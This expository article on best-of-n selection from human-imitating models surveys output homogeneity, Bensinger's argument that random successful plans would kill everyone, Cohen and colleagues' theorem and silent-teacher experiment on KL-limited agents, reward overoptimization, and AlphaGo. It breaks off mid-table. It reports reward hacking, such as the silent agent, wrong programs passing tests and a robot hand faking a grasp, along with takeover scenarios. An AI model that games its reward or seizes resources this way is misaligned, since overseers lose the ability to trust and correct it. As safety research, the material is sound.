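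Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found some evidence in *Artificial Hivemind* that reward models do this badly. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each example. The reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Jiang and colleagues suggest that current training methods assume a single shared standard of quality, and so fail to reward the variety in what people like.

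The same study measured how similar language models' answers are. For each of 100 open-ended requests, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each model, and report detailed results for 25 models. They converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and compared the vectors on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two models from the Qwen family gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

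*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examines this evidence and shows that the similarity threshold of 0.8 is less demanding than it looks. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 percent exceeded it. Much of the measured sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style. This doesn't explain all of it, because the answers in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often as these pairs did. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study had no human answers for comparison.

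*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with human answers across 13 languages. In every language, the models' answers were more alike than the human ones. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so switching to another model adds more variety than sampling the same one again. Because the pattern appears across languages, the paper argues that English-centred training text and preference training can't be the only causes. The similarity figures don't measure how much preference training contributes.

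Generate and test depends on the rare proposals, so an average is also the wrong measure for it. Schaeffer and colleagues' count of metaphors is more useful. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. The answers also included 35 other comparisons, 23 of which appeared fewer than seven times each. A scorer that rewarded unusual metaphors would have had plenty to choose from, despite the high average similarity.

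Much of that variety came from answers that listed several metaphors, most of which came from five of the models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared. Different prompts raised the measured diversity, so some of the narrowness is a default that an engineer can change without new training. Still, if a generator gives a river four times out of five, most of the selection effort is wasted on near-repetitions.

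### The argument from random plans

So far, a broad generator means only that selection has more candidates to choose from. In the MIRI essay on AGI ruin, Rob Bensinger argues that on very hard tasks the range of possible solutions is itself dangerous. He considers a plan drawn at random from those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, where the plans are written in a formal language and shorter ones are more likely to be drawn. He claims that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

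Bensinger points out that gathering resources and removing threats are generally useful, and that a task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that would also suffice for many other dangerous things. He says people would be in the way because they need food, water, air and sunlight, which the plan could use for something else, and because they might build a rival system that carries out a different plan. None of this requires a hostile or self-aware machine. Bensinger thinks the danger lies in the plans themselves, and he accepts that a minority of successful plans would be safe.

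The controversial step is the one from random plans to real systems. Bensinger says current machine learning is on course to produce systems that are, in the ways that matter, more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilization of human geniuses. He adds in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that the formal argument falls well short of supporting its conclusion. One can describe any process that produces plans as random sampling from some distribution, so the description proves nothing until someone specifies the distribution and explains how it differs from the one that human learning produces. Pope saw no reason why length in an existing formal language should describe how a neural network learns. He also argued that human plans come from several layers of search and still don't look random,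 which counts against expecting search to produce random-looking plans. Another commenter replied that humans would naturally not look random to other humans.

A commenter called dxu asked why the difference needs an exact description. If a network's learning biases differ from ours in some arbitrary way, dxu argued, it is unlikely to produce the same kinds of plans that we do. Pope answered that people's learning biases also differ, without making them all fundamentally hostile to one another, and that training on human data makes a network's biases at least somewhat human-like. He thought the evidence slightly or moderately favoured such convergence and justified no extreme position.

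Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, suggested restating the argument without the weighting by length. In his version, human plans come from a distribution whose unusual properties are due to human biology and culture. Large neural networks lack these features, so their plans will differ from ours much more than two people's plans differ from each other. This difference is a reason to expect disaster, because gathering resources and removing threats help with most goals. Kokotajlo agreed that training on human writing offers some hope, but he wanted a careful argument for that hope and placed the burden of proof on the optimists.

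Some participants in the thread argued that training resembles picking at random among all the networks that fit the data, with a bias towards simple ones. Even if they are right, the network's plans need not resemble a random pick from Bensinger's collection of all the plans that would work. A network that fits human text has to give human plans a high probability, and almost no plan in that collection looks human.

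Whether the argument applies to a system that selects from an imitator's proposals depends on how often the generator proposes lethal plans compared with human-style ones, and on how much more often the lethal plans succeed. Suppose the generator proposes a million human-style plans for every lethal one, and lethal plans are 100 times as likely to succeed. Among successful plans, human-style ones then outnumber lethal ones by 10,000 to 1. Now suppose the mix of proposals is the same, but the task is so hard that human-style plans succeed once in 10^12 attempts and lethal ones once in 1,000. Lethal plans then outnumber human-style ones by 1,000 to 1 among successful plans, although finding any successful plan takes around a billion draws. Pope's objection is therefore decisive for tasks that human-style plans can accomplish, but much weaker for the tasks Bensinger has in mind, which human-style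 plans almost never accomplish.

### An ideal imitator in an unprecedented situation

One commenter went much further than Pope and claimed that language models are distilled human thought and "not alien at all". A critic replied that the same reasoning would apply to a Solomonoff inductor, which plainly doesn't think like a person. Solomonoff induction is an idealized prediction method that no real computer can carry out. It treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of the data. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and programs that predict the data well gain weight at the expense of the others. The starting weights resemble the weighting by length in Bensinger's argument.

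In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study such an ideal predictor trained to imitate trustworthy people, and a second system that seeks reward under a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator. They assume that the reward imperfectly measures what the designers want and that coming close to the maximum reward is unacceptably risky, so the limit succeeds only if it keeps the system away from that maximum.

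Keeping an agent close to a good imitator of a person, as measured by KL divergence, doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to the person. Suppose the person would never send a certain email, but an otherwise exact imitator sends it once in 1,000 times. The person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

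Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an event E that is unprecedented in the system's history. They give the example of a situation in which the next action will probably result in an email to the White House.

1. Take any program that the imitator considers, and write a modified version. It behaves exactly like the original until E happens, and from then on it searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns nearly the maximum reward and follows it.
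2. The modified program has to include a description of E, a description of the reward, a number that tells the search when to stop, and a little extra code. Call the total extra length Δ bits. The modified program's starting weight is then at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. As long as E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions. No amount of data could have favoured one over the other, so the ratio of their weights is unchanged.
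4. The same holds for every program the imitator considers. When E happens for the first time, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs that now pursue the reward.
5. The imitator must then give every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities can never exceed Δ bits, and the KL divergence is an average of such logarithms.

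In symbols, with π for the reward-seeking policy and ξ for the imitator, the proof gives

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward function, h is the history so far, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave that history. The value v is any target below the best achievable reward, and d is a constant for the extra code. In words, the divergence is smaller than the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and the stopping point, plus a constant.

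The bound doesn't depend on how well the people behaved or on how long the system acts after the event. If the terms add up to 60 bits, the agent can pursue its reward for a billion steps with a total divergence from the imitator of 60 bits, because nearly all of the divergence comes at the moment of switching. The agent can also copy the imitator until something unprecedented happens and still have its full divergence limit available.

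More training data helps surprisingly little. The agent can't use simple events that have already happened, so as the data grows, E has to be more complicated. But there is always a simple event that hasn't happened yet, such as reaching a time step whose number has a very short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

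The theorem limits what Pope's objection can establish. In familiar situations, the data overwhelm the weighting by length, and an ideal imitator draws its plans much as people do. In a situation unlike any in the data, programs that differ only there haven't been tested, so their original weights still apply. Drawing plans by length therefore fairly describes part of what such a learner does outside its experience.

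A best-of-n system is in much less danger of producing a reward-seeking policy than a reinforcement learner with a generous KL limit. Picking the best of a million draws moves the output distribution at most 18.5 bits from the imitator's. If the reward-seeking policy is 60 bits away, even sampling whole sequences of actions from the imitator might produce it only about once in 10^18 draws.

### The experiment with a silent teacher

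To test whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues used the version of Mistral's language model Mixtral without preference training. Mixtral generated the student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning generated the teacher's. After each student reply, a small separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

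The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher stayed silent, the student often gave an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Empty turns are short, so a silent conversation fits in many more rewards than a real one. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, then needed very little to continue it. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change in spacing, and the agent was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation empty.

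Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the people the imitator was trained to imitate. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach a divergence of 10 nats and about 1.3 billion to reach 20.

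GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations and judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent 84.7 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total budget, silence became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. This halved the budget per word but didn't make the agents more human-like, so the researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per word.

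The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people don't show. As Cohen and colleagues say, it doesn't test the most alarming part of the theory, in which the behaviour is simple because it consists of pursuing the reward as effectively as possible. Silence is an easy pattern to continue whether or not it earns a reward.

### From the ideal imitator to trained networks

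The theorem relies on a learner that considers every program, including those that switch to reward-seeking. A trained network has a finite number of parameters, and nobody has shown that it assigns a comparable probability to such behaviour. Cohen and colleagues appeal to an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Even if that is true, a short program, such as one that searches through all possible policies, may take more computation to run than any network can do. A real imitator could therefore give the words "pursue the reward" a reasonable probability and still be unable to continue with a competent plan.

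The theorem also proves only that a suitable policy exists within the limit, not that reinforcement learning would find it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training method are too weak to fully exhibit the predicted failure. They argue that because Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, a problem with it may appear in real systems as they become more careful and open-minded.

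They also propose a different kind of imitator, which deliberately gives some actions zero probability. It keeps every explanation of the data that is still reasonably credible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability is the chance that the system stops and asks a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the credible explanations, which is very likely under the theory with suitable settings, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An action the person would never take therefore has zero probability, and neither selection nor reinforcement learning within a finite KL limit can raise it.

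Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that keeping a system away from radically inhuman behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people, and they expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

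## What the scorer contributes and how its errors get selected

The scorer chooses which of the generator's outputs the system returns, so changing the scorer can greatly change the result even when the generator's outputs stay the same. In *Whether or Where?*, a small language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and several reward models chose from this same pool. In one condition, the reward models saw the answers without the questions. Skywork's accuracy was highest when it chose from all 256 answers, while Tulu's peaked at four answers and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256. Most of this drop disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the format of Tulu's input may have mattered more than the missing information.

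### Which scorers reward familiar outputs

A reward model trained on people's preferences scores familiar text higher to the extent that those people preferred it, and its scores are less reliable for text unlike its training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) discusses the view that such unfamiliar text causes best-of-n to fail. One remedy is to favour answers that resemble the reward model's training data, but the paper finds this too conservative because it also excludes better answers that are only slightly unusual.

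A preference model can also push outputs away from familiar text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn that this holds at any length, and selection then favours excessively long answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers training methods without a separate reward model, found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

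A learned verifier is trained to predict whether an answer is correct, regardless of how familiar it is or whether people would like it, but it still has to generalize from its training examples. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies verifiers that score candidate actions for robots. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions that the verifier had scored too highly.

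Formal checkers and test suites mostly don't favour familiar solutions over unusual ones. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules, and a test suite runs a program and compares the results with the expected ones. Some checkers still exclude unusual solutions indirectly. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that verifiers for mathematics benchmarks often accept only some of the valid answers. An answer in an unusual form is presumably more likely to be rejected.

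Familiarity also doesn't affect an outcome in the world, such as the result of a game or the profit on a trade, unless the outcome depends on people's tastes, as sales do. But luck affects outcomes too, and the outcome scored may not be the one the designer wanted. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a program that learned to get a high score in a racing game without completing the course.

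### How selection divides between quality and error

Suppose each score is the sum of an output's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. On average, the highest of 1,000 scores is 3.2 of these standard deviations above the mean, or 4.6 units. Quality and error contribute equally to this on average, so only 2.3 of the 4.6 units come from quality. Without scoring error, the selected output's quality would average 3.2 units above the mean.

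Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal distributions. Measured from their averages,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the scorer's errors have three times the standard deviation of quality, only a tenth of a high score is quality. The best of 1,000 samples then scores about 10 units, of which 1 is quality. This Goodhart effect is mild because quality keeps rising as the budget grows, although the score overstates it by more and more.

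Errors with a heavier tail than quality change this result. In an invented example, quality is still normally distributed, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². The winning score among 1,000 proposals is typically around 32. Quality almost never exceeds 5, so nearly all of that score must be error, and the winner is hardly better than a random proposal. The table gives the average quality of the selected output, in standard deviations above the mean.

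| Draws | Perfect scorer | Normal error, same spread as quality | Error with tail 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for a system that accepts any output scoring above a cut-off. They assume that error and quality are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense), and that the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter. As the cut-off rises, the average quality of accepted outputs approaches that of unselected ones, because far out in a heavy tail, a somewhat larger error is only slightly rarer, while better quality quickly becomes much rarer. High scores therefore come from ordinary outputs with extreme errors. A companion theorem shows that if the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and quality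 has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

*Whether or Where?* gives matching results for best-of-n when quality has a maximum. With independent normal errors, the winner's average quality approaches that maximum as n grows. It levels off below the maximum if the error tail falls at a constant exponential rate, and returns to the average quality of a random proposal if the tail is heavy. For one mildly heavy-tailed error, the theory implies that quality eventually falls, but in simulations it was still rising at n = 512. A curve that rises over the tested range is therefore no evidence that a larger n is safe.

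### Errors that are largest for strange outputs

These results assume that the size of the scorer's error doesn't depend on the output. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where it does. Quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The scorer makes no errors on outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2 on the rest. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, so the output selected from a very large number of samples is at most about one standard deviation better than average.

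A learned scorer probably makes its largest errors on outputs unlike its training data. In another invented example, strange solutions make up 1 percent of proposals and have the same average and spread of quality as familiar ones. The scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar solutions and 2 on strange ones. The highest-scoring of 1,000 proposals is then strange about 42 percent of the time. Strange winners have an average quality of 0.9, compared with 3.0 for familiar winners.

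Increasing the budget from a thousand draws to a million makes the winners stranger and lowers their average quality from 2.1 to about 1.7. With a million draws, the winner is nearly always strange, although the highest-scoring familiar proposal has a quality of about 4.3. Strange proposals have no quality advantage here, so the scorer's errors alone make them common among the winners.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same kind of contest between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the scores in both groups are normal, and correct answers have the higher mean (μc against μw) but incorrect ones have the wider spread (σw against σc). Best-of-n at first improves and then gets worse. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

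n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, this happens at about 7 draws. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25, it happens at about 3,000. The formula is only a guide because it ignores how common correct answers are, but it implies that a modest difference in spread can decide whether a budget of 1,000 draws helps or harms.

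### Experiments with learned reward models

Gao and colleagues carried out the best-known experiment on this effect, which they call overoptimization. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a proxy and checked the winners with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

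gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this form using budgets of up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000 draws and found them accurate. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

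Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers outside the proxy's training distribution. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in openly available reward models. For example, Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that errors and quality depend on each other, so that the answers a reward model most overrates tend to be bad.

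*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. It varied the proxy's training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so large improvements require many times more data.

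Their theory explains this with a simplified model in which the answers' qualities are independent of each other. M comparisons can then provide information about at most 2M answers, and a selector can do no better than choose the best of those that suit the prompt. The useful number of draws therefore grows only about as fast as the number of relevant comparisons. Real reward models also generalize to new answers, which the simplified model leaves out. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted the results almost as well as the square root of a logarithm.

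*Whether or Where?* also tested 13 existing reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. For three of the reward models, accuracy on code fell from the second draw onwards, by as much as 17 percentage points at 32 draws. One of the three was Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, so size alone didn't prevent the problem. Failures were rare with 32 draws per prompt, but 32 draws provide very little information about the top thousandth of answers, which determines the outcome when a system draws thousands.

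### Softer selection

Softened best-of-n reduces the influence of any single overrated answer. The system draws n proposals, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(β × score). A very large β gives ordinary best-of-n, and β = 0 gives a random proposal.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, found in theory and experiments that softening helps most when the reward model is poor. Their analysis assumes that both true and estimated rewards have an upper limit, and measures the scorer's error by

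(1/β) log E[e^(β × error²)]

where E is the average over the generator's outputs. When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average squared error. As β grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any output. Aminian and colleagues use this measure to bound how far the selected output falls short of the best one, so a scorer's average accuracy says less about harder selection, and its worst mistake matters more.

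*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) says that for a broad class of selection methods, true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It proposes choosing the strength of selection to stop near the peak. However, *Whether or Where?* proves that independent normal errors never cause a fall, so the fall is not inevitable for every scorer.

Softening also ignores some of the useful information in the scores. In the robot experiments, no single β was best for both safety and task success under every type of error, and the researchers call the benefit modest. Drawing fewer proposals can work equally well. For the six failing combinations in *Whether or Where?*, limiting the number of draws and using a form of softened selection each improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over the best of 32. Both methods protect the system by giving up some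 of the selection pressure that the generate-and-test argument relies on, and neither enables a weak scorer to recognise an excellent strange solution.

### Tests that pass wrong answers

Many systems keep sampling answers until one passes a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this method on simple programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. One accepted program was meant to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The standard tests missed this mistake because they contained only whole numbers.

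Weaker models produced a larger share of such false positives. Even with unlimited attempts, some would have remained less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their programs that passed the standard tests were wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. False positives also broke requested naming conventions more often than correct programs did and were generally less readable.

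The share of false positives grew with the number of attempts, although each attempt was independent. Easy tasks drop out after a few attempts because a correct program soon appears, so late passes come mostly from hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) expresses this with a formula. If a share α of the generator's answers is correct, a wrong answer passes with probability ε, and a share ρ of all answers passes, then

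share of passing answers that are wrong = (1 − α)ε / ρ

Suppose a scorer passes every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, about 1 percent of the passing answers are wrong, but if only one in 1,000 is correct, about 91 percent are. Human experts who rechecked passing answers for *Mining or Synthesis?* found, as predicted, more false positives among answers that had taken more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

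*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) measures a verifier's errors before deciding how far to rely on it. The measurement has to cover both easy and hard tasks, because the same test can be trustworthy on one kind and nearly useless on the other.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who expect strong scorers to be available often argue that checking a solution is easier than producing one. This is clearly true of some problems, such as factoring large numbers. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no person would have thought of, and Stroebl and colleagues treat such checkers as free of false positives. If the checker rejects some correct proofs, the system usually needs only more draws. The assumption that a powerful scorer exists is most plausible here, although the formal statement the checker confirms may still differ from what its author meant.

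Elsewhere, a complete check can be harder than producing a plausible solution. A program should work on every input, but a test suite covers only some of them, which leaves loopholes that program searches exploit. The effects of a business plan or a new law may take years to appear. Human judgement can fail too, because people judge what they can see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

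Selecting a rare correct answer from many wrong ones requires an extremely reliable checker, even when checking each answer takes little effort. If one answer in a million is correct and the checker accepts one in 100,000 wrong answers, about ten wrong answers pass for every correct one. Most passing answers will be correct only if the checker's false-positive rate is lower than the share of answers that are correct. A checker that is right 99 percent of the time is therefore very useful when half the answers are good, but can't reliably identify a solution that the generator produces once in a million attempts.

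The generate-and-test argument assumes a powerful scorer, which is a demanding premise. Excellent solutions unlike anything people have written are probably rare among an imitator's proposals, so the scorer has to be extremely accurate to pick them out. If it learned from human examples, its training data also contains the least evidence about these solutions. Strong selection with such a scorer may still return something no person would have written, but that output may have been selected because of a scoring error.

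## How selection changes a human-like player in Go and chess

Go and chess are well suited to measuring what selection does to a human-like generator. Scoring errors do less damage in board games because the rules determine who has won. Researchers also have records of millions of human games, so they can count how often a program picks the same move as a person in the same position.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

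AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, combined a generator that imitated people with a scorer that estimated who would win. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. The generator was a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it to raise the probability of the human's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. On new positions, its top choice matched the human's move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system.

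Half of the score came from a value network. To train it, Silver and colleagues first copied the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning, with winning as the only reward. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. They then had the improved copy play itself and trained the value network to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game. An earlier attempt to train it on human games had failed because the network memorised the results.

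The other half of the score came from playing the game quickly to its end with a small network trained on human moves. Human play therefore influenced the score through this network and through the self-play, which had started from an imitator of human moves. But neither half of the score was higher because a move looked human.

A search connected the generator to the scorer. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position at the edge of what the search has explored. The program scores that position and updates the average score of every move on the path. At each step along the way, it picks the move with the highest value of

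Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average score so far, and P is its prior probability from the policy network. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. When the simulations end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

An invented example shows how the program can end up playing a move with a tiny prior. Suppose a position has two legal moves, a familiar one with a prior of 0.9999 and a strange one with a prior of 0.0001. Scores run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, c is 1, and an untried move counts as 0. If the familiar move also averages 0, the search first tries the strange move after about 10,000 simulations. The familiar move's bonus is then only about 0.01, so if the strange move averages 0.2, all further simulations go to it. After about 20,000 simulations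 in total, the strange move has the most visits, so the program plays it.

The prior delays the strange move but can't outweigh a lasting difference in score. How long the delay lasts depends on how good the familiar move looks. If the familiar move's score averaged 0.1, the search would not try the strange move until about the millionth simulation, but if that score averaged −0.1, it would do so after about 100, however small the prior. The search therefore isn't subject to the limit on best-of-n, which can't make any output more than n times as likely. Best-of-n can select a strange proposal only if the generator produces it, whereas a Go program has a complete list of legal moves and uses the generator to decide which to examine first.

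Silver and colleagues also found that the human-trained policy network worked better in the search than a stronger copy trained further by self-play. They suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. So a generator with varied proposals can be more useful to a selector than a stronger but narrower one.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. David Silver, who led the project, explained on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that players learn very young to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was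 a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", but doesn't explain where the figure comes from or whose choice it describes. A network trained on human games produces such estimates, so the figure plausibly refers to a human player.

A low probability is more informative for a single Go move than for a long text, because a player has only about 250 legal moves. Someone choosing at random would play any given move about once in 250 times, which is 40 times as often as once in 10,000. If the 1-in-10,000 figure does describe human play, strong players actively avoided this move, which fits the commentators' first reaction.

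Bailey asks in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* whether the search might never have tried the move. The search rule eventually leads to every legal move, but a real search has limited time. The published design also describes the version that played Fan Hui. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) rate that version at about 3100 on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength, and the version that played Lee Sedol at about 3700. Move 37 shows that a system that began with human games could make a successful move that experts took for an error, but it doesn't show how much each part of the system contributed.

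Lee Sedol's move 78 helped him win the fourth game of the same match, and Google DeepMind gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Strong human players also consider several moves and check where they lead, so their best moves can be very unlikely under a model of what people usually play.

Silver also says in the interview that AlphaGo misjudged a position for tens of moves in about one game in five, which the team called a delusion. This happened after move 78, and AlphaGo began to play oddly. The team couldn't reliably tell a correct but unfamiliar judgement from an error. In the fifth game they were convinced that another delusion had started, and realised only in the last few moves that AlphaGo's favourable estimate was right.

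Silver adds that players now regard the idea behind move 37 as reasonable and part of Go knowledge. Whether a move counts as strange therefore depends on which human games we compare it with, and move 37 may not count as strange compared with games played after 2016.

### Play without human examples

Silver and Hassabis describe AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started with random moves and played against itself, using a search to choose its moves. Its network learned to predict those moves and the winner of each game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

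Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the AlphaGo Zero research paper, which suggested that the program's strategy might be "qualitatively different to human play". Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* has a longer quotation, which says the program had found fundamental elements of human Go knowledge as well as strategies outside it. Some human habits are evidently good ways to win, and a program can discover them without copying people.

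Comparing AlphaGo Zero with the original AlphaGo doesn't isolate the effect of training on human games, because AlphaGo Zero also used one network instead of two and no longer used a fast network to play games to the end. Its results show that superhuman play doesn't require a human-like generator, but they don't measure how much training on human games made the original AlphaGo's style more human.

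### Measuring likeness with and without search

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how search changes an imitator's agreement with people. For chess, they used Maia, a family of networks that imitate players at different levels. Maia1100, Maia1500 and Maia1900 were each trained on roughly 10 million games from the Lichess website between players rated within a 100-point band, such as 1900 to 1999. For Go, the researchers trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016.

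Each network was combined with the same kind of search, which ran 50 simulations (playouts) per move. The networks that scored positions had also learned from human games, unlike AlphaGo's value network.

The constant c sets how strongly the human prior holds. Once the search settles, Q plus the bonus is about equal for all the moves it keeps trying, because any move with a higher total would get the next simulations. Rearranging the rule gives each move's approximate share of the simulations:

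share ≈ (c/√N) × P / (K − Q)

K makes the shares add up to one. The shares are close to the human prior when c is very large, and nearly all simulations go to the highest-scoring move when c is very small. Jacob and colleagues cite Grill and colleagues' result that this kind of search approximately maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the prior.

For example, suppose one of two moves has a prior of 10 percent and scores 0.2 higher than the other. Of 50 playouts, that move gets about 11 percent when c = 10, 22 percent when c = 2, and 70 percent when c = 0.5.

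The table shows how often the program's top choice matched the human's move, in percent. Smaller values of c mean a weaker human prior.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Maia1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
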